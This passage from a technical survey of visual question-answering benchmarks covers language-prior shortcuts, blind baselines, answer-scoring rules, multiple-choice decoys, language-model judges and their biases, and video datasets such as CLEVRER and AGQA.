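Balancing the answers across a whole dataset, as COCO-QA does, does not stop a model from guessing. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions about whether there is a clock, 98 of them with the answer "yes", and 100 questions of another kind, 98 of them with the answer "no". The answers are balanced overall, half "yes" and half "no", but a model can get 98% right from the questions alone.

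The answer therefore has to remain uncertain after the model has read the question. The usual measure of this is conditional entropy:

H(A | Q) = −Σ_q P(q) Σ_a P(a | q) log₂ P(a | q)

Here q runs over the questions and a over the answers. If we treat each kind of question in the example as one q, the entropy of the answers is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. Given the question, it falls to about 0.14 bits.

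Goyal and colleagues raised this uncertainty by finding a second photograph for each question in the 2015 dataset. The result is VQA v2, which they made as follows:

1. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a program uses these to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original.
2. A crowd worker sees the question, its answer and the 24 photographs, and picks one for which the question makes sense but the answer is different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph has to show a woman.
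3. Ten other workers answer the question about the new photograph.

A model given only the question can't tell the two photographs apart, so it must get at least one of them wrong whenever their answers differ. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as the original.

For 22% of the questions, the worker found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the question concerned a small object that the similar photographs lacked. In other cases the answer rarely varies, as with "What color is the banana?", so the unpaired questions include some of the easiest to guess. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the old one.

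Goyal and colleagues then trained and tested several models on the two versions of the data. The "smaller balanced set" is about as large as the original training set.

| Model | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained on smaller balanced set, tested on balanced | Trained on full balanced set, tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
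| LSTM, question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| LSTM with the image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt, an attention network | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Models trained on the original questions scored six to seven points lower on the balanced ones, whether or not they used the image. Some of the drop could be due to the new photographs, which are hard to tell apart from the old ones. But the question-only network doesn't use images and its score dropped just as much, so the weaker language priors probably explain most of the drop.

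Training on balanced data helped somewhat. When the balanced training set was the same size as the original, the networks that used images improved by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while the question-only network barely changed. HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%, but got both right in only 17.7%, up from 13.5%. A network without images could still answer 43% of the questions in VQA v2 correctly.

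### Different answers in training and testing

The language priors that remain in VQA v2 are the same in its training and test questions, so a model still benefits from learning them. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which rearranges the questions so that these priors would mislead a model.

Questions that begin with the same few words and have the same answer form a group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white", but not if the dog is black. Each group goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. A program assigns the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training. In the version made from the 2015 data, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing"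 in the test set.

The following table gives results for the version made from VQA v2:

| Model | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP | Yes/no questions, VQA v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| LSTM with the image | 51.6% | 19.7% | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| Neural module network | 51.6% | 27.5% | 73.4% | 38.9% |
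| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

Every model scored below 50% on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP. Poor image recognition alone would have left them near 50%, so they must have been relying on the answers they learned in training.

VQA-CP became a popular test for methods meant to reduce bias, and scores rose quickly. Teney and colleagues showed that a high score can mean little, because a method that never uses the image can get one. Their method groups questions into 65 types by their first few words and counts how often each answer appears in training for each type. It then picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to its count. If a type has 80 "yes" answers and 20 "no" answers in training, the method answers "no" 80% of the time.

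The method works because VQA-CP puts each group of questions entirely in either the training set or the test set, which makes common training answers rare in the test set. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on counting, while the best published methods it was compared with scored 72.8% and 31.1%. It got almost none of the other questions right, since they have too many possible answers.

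Most of the published methods relied in some way on the same reversal. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so researchers often tuned their models on the test set. They also tended to measure ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more even, and this hid how much accuracy the model trained on VQA-CP had lost on ordinary questions. Teney and colleagues recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers.

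*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports a similar problem with methods that train a model to look at the relevant part of the picture. Training models to look at irrelevant or random parts produced the same gains on VQA-CP. Both kinds of training apparently helped by making the models rely less on common answers. This may be why a method that had worked well on VQA-CP lowered accuracy on GQA's rare answers in the test by Kervadec and colleagues.

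### Shortcuts that use the picture

A model that uses the image can still take a shortcut. If a question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the photograph shows a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2's training set for rules like this.

They reduced each example to an unordered set of the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the picture, and the answer. A program looked for combinations that occurred in about eight or more examples. It turned these into rules that predict an answer from words and objects, and kept the rules that were right at least 30% of the time. It dropped a longer rule if a shorter one gave the same answer more reliably.

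The search found about 1.12 million rules. Around 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the remaining 90% or so combine the two. Many of these overlap, since a rule for "what", "animal" and a giraffe counts separately from one that also includes the word "these". A rule can also be sensible, because a racket is good evidence of tennis. It becomes a problem when a model applies it to a question like "What sport field is in the background?", where the photograph shows a racket but the right answer is "soccer".

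To test for this, Dancette and colleagues collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. They call this test VQA-CE, for "counterexamples".

| Method | All questions | Counterexamples | Questions that some rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules, combined | 42.3% | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| Question-only network | 44.1% | 11.6% | 58.6% |
| BottomUp | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
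| VilBERT, trained on additional images and captions | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

The large drops don't prove that the networks use the rules, because the counterexamples would be harder anyway. They include fewer yes/no questions, for instance. The answers to individual questions are better evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when a question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture shows a skateboard. The rule matches 31 validation questions and is wrong for four of them, but both BottomUp and VilBERT answered "skateboarding" all 31 times.

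Dancette and colleagues also applied seven bias-reduction methods to BottomUp. Six of them had raised its score on VQA-CP by 4.5 to 19.2 points, but on the counterexamples the effects of all seven ranged from −1.7 to +0.5 points. The methods counter the artificial reversal of answers in VQA-CP, but did very little about the patterns that occur naturally in people's questions and photographs.

### Questions from people who need the answer

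The crowd workers who wrote the 2015 questions could already see the answers. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) instead used questions from blind people who wanted to know about their surroundings. The blind users had taken a photograph with a phone app released in 2011, recorded a spoken question about it and received a reply. The resulting dataset, VizWiz, has about 31,000 questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers.

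VizWiz questions have a median length of five words, and the most common one is "What is this?" Others include "When is the expiration date?" and "What type of soup is this?" Some begin with "Hi" or "Okay", and some are incomplete because the recording started late, as in "oven set to thanks?" Only 4.8% have a yes/no answer and 1.7% have a number as the answer, compared with 38% and 12% in the 2015 dataset. Someone trying to identify a tin has little reason to ask whether it contains tomato soup when they can ask what it contains.

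A blind user also can't check whether the photograph shows what the question is about. The photograph may be blurred or dark, a finger may cover the lens, or the label may be on the other side of the tin. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the ten crowd workers answered that the image was unsuitable or the question unanswerable.

Three networks trained on VQA v2 scored about 14% on VizWiz, while people scored 75%. The networks could choose only from the 3,000 most common answers in VQA v2, and 824 of these are among the 3,000 most common in VizWiz. Further training on VizWiz raised their scores to about 47%, but most of the improvement came from learning when to answer "unanswerable". Gurari and colleagues classified 34.6% of the test questions as unanswerable, and one network's accuracy on these rose from 7% to 77%, which accounts for about 24 (0.346 × 70) of the 32 points it gained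 overall. On the questions with open answers, which make up 59% of the test, it improved only from 16% to 29%.

Human-written questions can differ greatly from the questions people ask when they need help. VizWiz also has gaps, because the researchers protected privacy by removing photographs of things like prescriptions, bank statements and addressed mail, which blind people may particularly want help with. A model could also get roughly a third of VizWiz questions right by always answering "unanswerable".

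Whether a VizWiz question has an answer depends largely on the photograph. With artificial questions, the text often reveals whether they are answerable. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a simple classifier given only the questions can perfectly separate the answerable and unanswerable ones in one part of the MM-UPD benchmark. The benchmark's makers created the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard wording.

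*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions for Proactive Visual Interpretations* (2025) hides a blind user's question from a model, has the model describe the photograph, and checks whether the description answers the question.

### Removing questions that need no picture

Vision-language models can also answer some questions from general knowledge, without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives the example "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which comes with a map but can be answered without it. Asking for the capital of the highlighted area would make the map necessary. Another question, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contains its own answer.

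The same study introduced MMStar, which uses text-only language models to filter out such questions. Its makers gathered 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks and gave them to eight language models without the images. They kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models got right, and three experts then selected 1,500 of these. On the final set, 22 text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, where chance is 24.6%. The scores well below chance probably came from models that refused to answer without an image.

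This filter also discards good questions. If eight models guess independently among four options, three or more will be right about 32% of the time, so the filter would discard about that share of the questions that require the image. For yes/no questions, the figure is 86%.

Nor does the filter catch patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark's own answers, which is why Brown and colleagues could still raise a blind model's score on MMStar with their Test-set Stress-Test. A model may also have met the questions during its training. To detect this, MMStar's makers define multi-modal leakage as

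ML = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

where S_wv is a vision-language model's score without images and S_t is the score of the language model it was built from. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, against 25.7% for its language model, which gives a leakage of 17.9 points. Adding the images raised its score only to 44.8%.

The term "leakage" can be misleading, though. Monkey-Chat has a leakage of 17.6 points on MMStar, but it scores 24.8% without images, which is almost exactly chance. Its language model scored 7.2%, so the difference probably shows only that Monkey-Chat guessed where the language model often didn't.

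*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test of whether a question could be answered without its picture. MMMU's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, so people wrote them to test students. One is about the stages of a virus infection labelled in a figure. A text-only model responded that it couldn't see the figure, then chose the correct order from memory.

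Four language models answered each question ten times. The researchers removed a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times, which rarely happens by luck. They then sampled 1,800 questions, increased the number of options from four to ten, and discarded another 70 after an expert review. They also made a second version in which the question appears inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model receives no separate text.

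GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original MMMU and 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options. With ten options it scored 54.0%, and with the question inside the image, 49.7%. Part of the drop from 64.7% to 54.0% comes from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 64.7% with four options and 58% with ten. The other four points or so suggest that the new decoys were also harder to rule out.

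Older benchmarks still contain many questions that can be answered without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) reports an average text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. *DatBench* (2026) filters existing benchmarks with 27 models and finds that nearly all of the models can answer some AI2D questions from the text alone.

Estimates of how many questions can be answered without the image depend on how researchers count them. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) without the image. The set includes 2,280 multiple-choice questions and 536 yes/no questions. If all the multiple-choice questions had four options, and five models guessed at random, at least one model would be right on about 2,260 questions, even if none answered an open question correctly. The 46% is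 therefore weak evidence that the text reveals the answers.

Several recent benchmarks have checked from the start whether models can answer without the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tests models on a Polish benchmark without the image and, separately, without the question, to measure how well they can answer from the picture and the options. In *HumanVQA* (2026), removing the image lowers the range of models' scores from 57–94% to 49–60%. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) generates questions from the images instead of having people write them, and six open models lost 34 to 61 points on its basic questions without the image. These losses are far larger than the 7.4 points in the 2015 dataset, although today's models are also much better at interpreting images.

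Open answers make lucky guesses rarer but do not eliminate them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and other media from its 522 tasks and ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on each task three times. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times. Most of its successes were on questions with two plausible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach the director. Another question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model answered a flood or mudflow, which it could infer from the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers". It then described uprooted trees and broken logs, although it had received no picture.

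## How answers are scored

Exact matching is enough to score a templated question because it has one computed answer. But a free-text question can have several good answers, such as "white", "tan" and "off-white" for the same wall, and the scoring program needs some way to accept them. Most benchmark makers have dealt with this by keeping answers short, even when the questions are free-text.

### Ten human answers per question

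For the 2015 free-text dataset, Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from ten different workers, and asked for a brief phrase instead of a full sentence. A model's answer earns

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

so three matches are enough for full marks. Before comparing answers, the program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles.

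The published scores use a slightly stricter version of the simple rule, which makes them comparable with the scores for people. A person's answer has only nine others to match, so for models the program leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten results. If two of the ten people gave the model's answer, the simple rule gives 2/3, or 0.67. In the stricter version, eight of the ten sets of nine people contain both matches and give 2/3, while the other two contain only one match and give 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.60.

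| People who gave the model's answer | Simple rule | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under this rule, if six people say "yes" and four say "no", both answers get full marks. If all ten people answer differently, no answer can score more than 0.30.

Exact matching is workable here because 89% of the answers are a single word. Agrawal and colleagues decided against word vectors, which often treat "left" and "right" as similar. They also rejected the usual machine translation scores, which compare runs of several words and so have little to compare in a one-word answer.

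People agreed with one another far less on questions that weren't yes/no. Their accuracy was about 96% on yes/no questions, 44% on questions beginning with "where" and 21.5% on those beginning with "why". Some answers differ only in wording, such as "happy" and "joyful", but the program counts them as disagreement, so a model could correctly explain why something happened and still get no marks.

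The rule also depends on models phrasing their answers the way the workers did. The networks of 2015 mostly did, because they picked from the 1,000 most common answers. Newer models write their own, and the official scoring program can mark correct answers wrong. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, used the program to score 12 models that were asked to answer VQA v2's questions in short words or phrases. GPT-4o scored 32%, which rose to 88% after people corrected the program's mistakes. The official ranking of the 12 models was almost unrelated to the ranking from a more reliable method (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 means the same order).

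### Partial credit for similar words

In 2014, Malinowski and Fritz introduced WUPS, a score for DAQUAR that gives partial credit for similar answers. It uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close two words are in a tree of categories. "Carton" and "box" have a similarity of 0.94, but "stove" and "fire extinguisher" have 0.82. To reduce the credit for such wrong answers, they set a threshold, usually 0.9, and divide any similarity below it by ten. "Stove" then scores only 0.082 when the correct answer is "fire extinguisher".

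Some of DAQUAR's answers are lists, so the score for an answer A and a reference T is

min( Π_{a in A} max_{t in T} WUP(a, t), Π_{t in T} max_{a in A} WUP(a, t) )

The score uses two products. One multiplies together the similarities between each word in the answer and its closest match in the reference, and the other does the same for each word in the reference and its closest match in the answer, so both extra and missing objects lower the score.

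The WUPS score depends heavily on the threshold. One system with a plain accuracy of 12.47% on a set of human-written questions had a WUPS score of 16.49% with a threshold of 0.9 and 50.28% with no threshold.

### Multiple choice and the Visual7W decoys

Multiple choice makes exact scoring possible again, even when the options are long. But a model can then use clues in the options to choose its answer.

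Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied this in Visual7W, a dataset of about 140,000 questions with four options each. People had written the three decoys for each question after reading the question and its correct answer, but without seeing the photograph. Chao and colleagues trained a simple network on different parts of the data:

| Information given | Network | People |
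|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | – |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |

A network given only the answer options could get more than half the questions right, compared with 25% by chance. Adding the question to the image and options raised its accuracy by only 3.3 points. People could often answer without the question too. If the options are "dog", "tiger", "lion" and "cat" and the photograph shows a dog, a person can choose correctly without knowing that the question was which animal is running.

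The clue in the options is how often each answer is correct. Chao and colleagues scored each option by

times correct / (times correct + times used as a decoy / 3)

using counts from the training set, and gave options that never appeared there 0.5. An answer that was correct 30 times and a decoy 30 times scores 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. Picking the option with the highest score was right 48.7% of the time. It works because people made up many decoys that are seldom or never the correct answer to anything.

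Chao and colleagues recommend that decoys be plausible given the question, plausible given the image, and as likely as the correct answer to be correct elsewhere in the dataset. Few wrong answers are plausible given both the question and the image, so the researchers combine two automatic methods, which take the correct answers to similar questions about any image and to different questions about the same image.

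With three decoys of each kind, the score expected from random guessing falls to 14.3%. The retrained network scored 17.7% when given only the options, 23.6% when also given the image, 37.8% when given the options and the question, and 52.0% when given all three. People scored 84.1%. The new decoys therefore removed most of the network's advantage from seeing the options alone, although adding the question still helped it a lot, even without the image.

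Using only one kind of decoy can make questions easier to answer without the image. When all the decoys came from the same image, the network scored 84.1% from the question and options alone. This was probably because only one option was the right sort of answer, such as the only colour in the list.

Automatically generated decoys can also turn out to be correct answers. Chao and colleagues filter out near-synonyms with the similarity measure that WUPS uses, but "lady" and "woman" score only 0.63 on it, while "cat" and "dog" score 0.86.

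Zhang and colleagues instead use GPT-4o to write the decoys, or wrong answers. Their system proposes decoys based on typical mistakes, such as misreading the image, and selects the hardest. It then checks that only one option is right and revises the decoys if necessary. On MMMU's questions, four models averaged 40.7% accuracy with these decoys and 41.8% with the original human-written ones. Human reviewers accepted 95% of the converted questions that received the checker's top rating and 51% of those that received its lowest.

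Recent video benchmarks still have weak decoys. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) give the example of an EgoSchema question that asks which two materials someone used to stir paint. Only one of the five options names two materials. They also tried five fixed rules that need no model, such as always choosing the longest option, on six video benchmarks. The best rule for each benchmark scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance, though they picked it after seeing the results.

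Exact scoring also requires a correct answer key. Piercy and colleagues had annotators check LVBench, a benchmark of long videos. They excluded 19 of its 1,549 questions as unanswerable and corrected the answers to 313 of the rest. Some questions had two identical options, only one of which counted as right.

### Labels and punctuation

The way a benchmark labels its options can matter more than their content. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues tested seven models on five benchmarks, using 48 formats that varied the labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals), the punctuation around them, and the separator between options. They also rotated the order of the options to rule out a preference for certain positions.

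On the MMBench benchmark, LLaVA-OV scored 85.3% with labels like "(A)" and 9.3% with labels like "(a)" when commas separated the options. It seems to have given a usable label for only 11% of the questions in the second format, so unusable replies caused nearly all of the drop. Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the problem to how some models split text into units. A model may treat "(a" as a single unit, so the label "a" never appears by itself.

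Newer models seem less sensitive to format. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy on V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across the formats. Piercy and colleagues found that shuffling the options or replacing letters with numbers changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score on a benchmark by at most 1.3 points. A difference of a few points can still change the ranking of closely matched models.

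### Language models as judges

A long free-text answer rarely matches a reference word for word, so benchmark makers increasingly use a language model as a judge. Piercy and colleagues give the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the video. The judge returns a score from 0 to 100, where 80 means "mostly correct", and they count an answer as right if it scores at least 80. They instruct the judge to ignore differences in phrasing and not to reward length. The judge may give 60 to 80 for a count that is off by one, similar to the partial credit in VSI-Bench.

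Other benchmarks give the judge additional information. *MMOU* (2026) adds a caption describing the video's images and sound. *LongVQUBench* (2026), which tests how well models assess video quality, supplies a rubric, or list of points that a good answer should contain. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), whose questions are about films, divides the rubric into separate claims. The judge marks each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted, so a long answer can earn partial credit.

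Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its decisions with people's. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

On the image questions in *SpatiaLab* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with the majority vote of three people nearly as well as the three agreed with one another. The judge's kappa with the majority vote was 0.74, and a similar measure of agreement among the three people was 0.77. For open questions about long videos, *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.61 on a random sample but 0.91 in a full check of 300 decisions.

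The difference between kappas of 0.61 and 0.91 may have little to do with the judge. If a judge and a person each accept 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 93% agreement gives a kappa of 0.61. When each accepts half the answers, 95.8% agreement gives about 0.92. The answers in the full check were about evenly split between right and wrong. The annotators also saw the judge's decision before making their own, which may have raised agreement.

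Agreement tends to be lower when judges give grades instead of a yes or no. In *MM-OPERA* (2025), which asks models to explain associations between images, the judge gave exactly the same score as people in 78% of 300 cases and was never more than one point away. On medical images, *Med-CMR* (2025) reports rank correlations of about 0.8 with two annotators. *LF-VideoQA* compares three judges with one another and reports kappas between 0.71 and 0.78, but this comparison would not reveal a mistake that all three share.

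### Judges that prefer longer and more detailed answers

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that receive an image, a question and two answers and choose the better one. On one set of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

When comparing two answers, GPT-4o mostly chose the more detailed one. Its choice matched people's preference 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more detailed answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less detailed one. In one example, a judge model chose an answer that invented a name for a park over one that correctly said the image showed no name. When asked the question directly, the same model answered that it couldn't tell.

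Detailed answers are usually longer, but length explains only part of the 59-point difference in GPT-4o's agreement. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of similar length, the difference fell to 44.6 points.

These judges had no reference answer, but most VQA benchmarks supply one, so the problem is probably smaller there. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer to use as a reference, the difference fell from 59.0 to 48.9 points, and a correct reference should reduce it more.

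Judges also differ in how much they favour long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on text tasks by having them compare answers with longer versions that were no better. At least three preferred the longer versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. A different paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (2025), tested open models as judges on questions about charts and found that the most accurate, LLaVA-Critic-7B, was also the most biased towards long answers. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is fair to short answers.

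*MM-OPERA* reports a correlation of 0.376 between answer length and score, and treats this as minimal bias. But longer answers may score higher because they are better, so the figure can't show how much of the correlation is bias.

### Changing the judge

An answer's score can depend on which model judges it, even when each judge's scores are stable. When Piercy and colleagues ran the same judge three times on the same answers, the scores typically varied by a few hundredths of a point. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge changed the share of answers counted as right by up to 11.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini scored Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on NExT-QA but higher on EgoSchema, so adding a fixed number of points to one judge's scores would not make them comparable with the other's.

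Even a new version of the same judge can change the scores. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024, to grade 12 models' answers on MM-Vet. The August version gave scores about 6% higher, mainly because it tended to give nearly correct answers 1.0 instead of 0.9. Both versions ranked the models in the same order. Researchers therefore have difficulty comparing a new result with an old one unless they can still run the old judge, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn it.

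### The same questions with and without options

The best network of Agrawal and colleagues scored 57.8% on open questions and 62.7% when given 18 options for each question. The difference was small partly because the network chose from a fixed list of answers even on the open questions.

For models that write their own answers, the difference can be much larger. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tested models on about 50 questions about the order in which characters wear different outfits. LLaVA-NeXT-Video fell from 23.3% with options to 2.9% without, InternVL2 from 38.0% to 13.0%, and a Qwen model from 37.2% to 19.2%. The three models gave 151 open answers between them, and none was completely right. But the open version asked for a description of every outfit in order, which is harder than recognising the right sequence in a list.

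Piercy and colleagues offer a more detailed comparison. They removed the options from six video benchmarks and used the text of the correct option as the reference. They also had a language model match each open answer to the closest option, without seeing the video. These are the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash:

| Benchmark | With options | Open, Claude judge | Open, GPT judge | Open answer matched to an option | With options, no video |
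|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% | 40.3% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% | 47.6% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% | 40.4% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 49.4% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% | 37.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% | 26.7% |

On EgoSchema, the open score is 50 to 58 points lower than the multiple-choice score, but most of this gap comes from the grading. Matching the same open answers to the options recovers 73.9%, so the model's answers were usually closer to the right option than to the others, but left out or changed enough details to fall below the judge's threshold of 80. Matching recovers much less on LVBench and Video-MME v2.

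The size of the drop also depends on the threshold. Across all models and agents tested, the average difference between the two forms was 13.0 points when a rating of 50 counted as right, 29.1 points at 80, and 42.2 points at 90.

Answer options might also help a model decide what to look for in a video. Piercy and colleagues tested this with agents, systems that search a video in several steps. Each agent finished its search without the options and received them only when it had to answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was no more than 3.4 points below the score with options from the start. The options therefore helped mainly with the final choice. They may have clarified what kind of answer was expected or let the agent rule out wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

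## Longer questions about real video

With video, designers can ask about the order of events, how long they last and what causes them. A photograph can show a person holding a dish beside an open refrigerator, but not whether they picked up the dish before or after opening the door. In a video, the evidence for an answer may also be spread across scenes minutes or hours apart.

Video also allows a new shortcut, in which a model may be able to answer from a single frame. Suppose the question is what a man does after putting on an apron, and one frame shows him in an apron chopping onions. The model can answer without following the order of events. A blind baseline wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because the model still needs that frame.

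### Simulated collisions in CLEVRER

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) applied CLEVR's approach to video, using 20,000 simulated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders moving and colliding on a table. No two objects in a video share the same colour, material and shape, so naming all three always identifies one object. A program records when each object enters or leaves the scene or hits another object, and links these events in a causal graph. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the first collision is one of the causes of the second.

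Templates turn these records into about 305,000 questions of four kinds:

| Kind | Questions | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | "How many metal objects are moving when the video ends?" | One word |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | Which objects or events were responsible for another event | All correct options out of up to four |
| Predictive | 14,298 | Which event will happen after the video ends | Two options |
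| Counterfactual | 37,253 | "Without the gray object, which event will happen?" | All correct options out of up to four |

Yi and colleagues left out questions about fixed properties, which a single frame could answer. For the predictive questions, they simulated seven seconds of motion and showed only the first five. A simulator can also rerun a scene without one of its objects to check what would have happened, which someone annotating real footage cannot do.

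A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it judges every option correctly. These are some of the results:

| Method | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| LSTM without the video | 34.7% | 13.6% | 23.2% | 3.1% |
| MAC, adapted for video | 85.6% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| MAC, also given labelled object outlines | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
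| NS-DR | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |

MAC, which was among the better networks on GQA, could answer descriptive questions about the videos but did little better than guessing on the other kinds. The wording of the explanatory questions also gave some clues to the answers. The LSTM without the video judged 59.7% of the individual options correctly, compared with 59.5% for MAC and 50% by chance.

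The predictive scores are weaker than they look. A method that always gave the same answer for both options scored 0%, so exactly one of the two events must happen in each question. Picking one event at random would therefore score about 50%, and none of the ordinary networks that Yi and colleagues tested reached that.

CLEVRER introduced NS-DR, a system that detects the objects in a video, translates the question into a functional program and uses a learned model of physics to predict the motion. Training it required object outlines and programs, which are hard to obtain for real footage. It did worst on counterfactual questions, where it has to predict motion over a longer time.

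Researchers have since improved on these scores. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) mentions a 2022 system that reached 93% on at least one kind of question, and *Think before You Simulate* (2025) reports the best results up to then on all four kinds. *Asking the World* (2026) tests a physical reasoning system on 1,000 CLEVRER videos.

### AGQA and its blind baselines

*AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021) extended GQA's method to real video. It used 9,600 videos of everyday activities, about 30 seconds long on average. The videos already had annotations marking the start and end of each action, as well as scene graphs for individual frames. The template "What did they <relationship> <time> <action>?" can become "What did they tidy after snuggling with a blanket?" To answer it, a program finds the snuggling, looks for tidying that happened later, and returns the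 object tidied.

The labels are harder to use when the order of actions matters. Annotators often marked "taking a pillow" as ending after "holding a pillow" had begun, so the researchers adjusted the times to put the actions in order. Questions like "Did they hold a blanket before looking out of the window?" are also ambiguous if the person holds the blanket throughout the video. The answer is "yes" if any earlier frame counts, but "no" if the holding has to finish first. A later version of AGQA uses the first reading.

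The engine generated 192 million questions from 28 programs and 269 wordings. The researchers then balanced the answers, first for each type of reasoning and then for each concept within it, and made at least half of the questions open, which left 3.9 million questions. Crowd workers judged 86% of a sample of the answers correct, so roughly one in seven questions has a wrong or unclear answer.

The balancing did not stop models from guessing. A network called HCRN scored 47.4% with the video and 47.0% without it, and the best network scored only 47.7%. On questions about the order of events, HCRN did slightly better without the video (62.1%) than with it (61.3%).

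In *AGQA 2.0*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2022) traced much of this to the phrases about time. Their first version had balanced all questions about holding a dish as a single group, half "yes" and half "no". But a person is more likely to be holding a dish before opening a refrigerator than before lying down, so a model could use the time phrase as a clue. The new version balances questions about "holding a dish before opening the refrigerator" separately. On questions about whether something happened, HCRN's score without the video fell from 72.1% to 50.1%.

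The new version has 2.27 million balanced questions. HCRN's results on the two versions compare as follows:

| Questions | AGQA, with video | AGQA, without | AGQA 2.0, with video | AGQA 2.0, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
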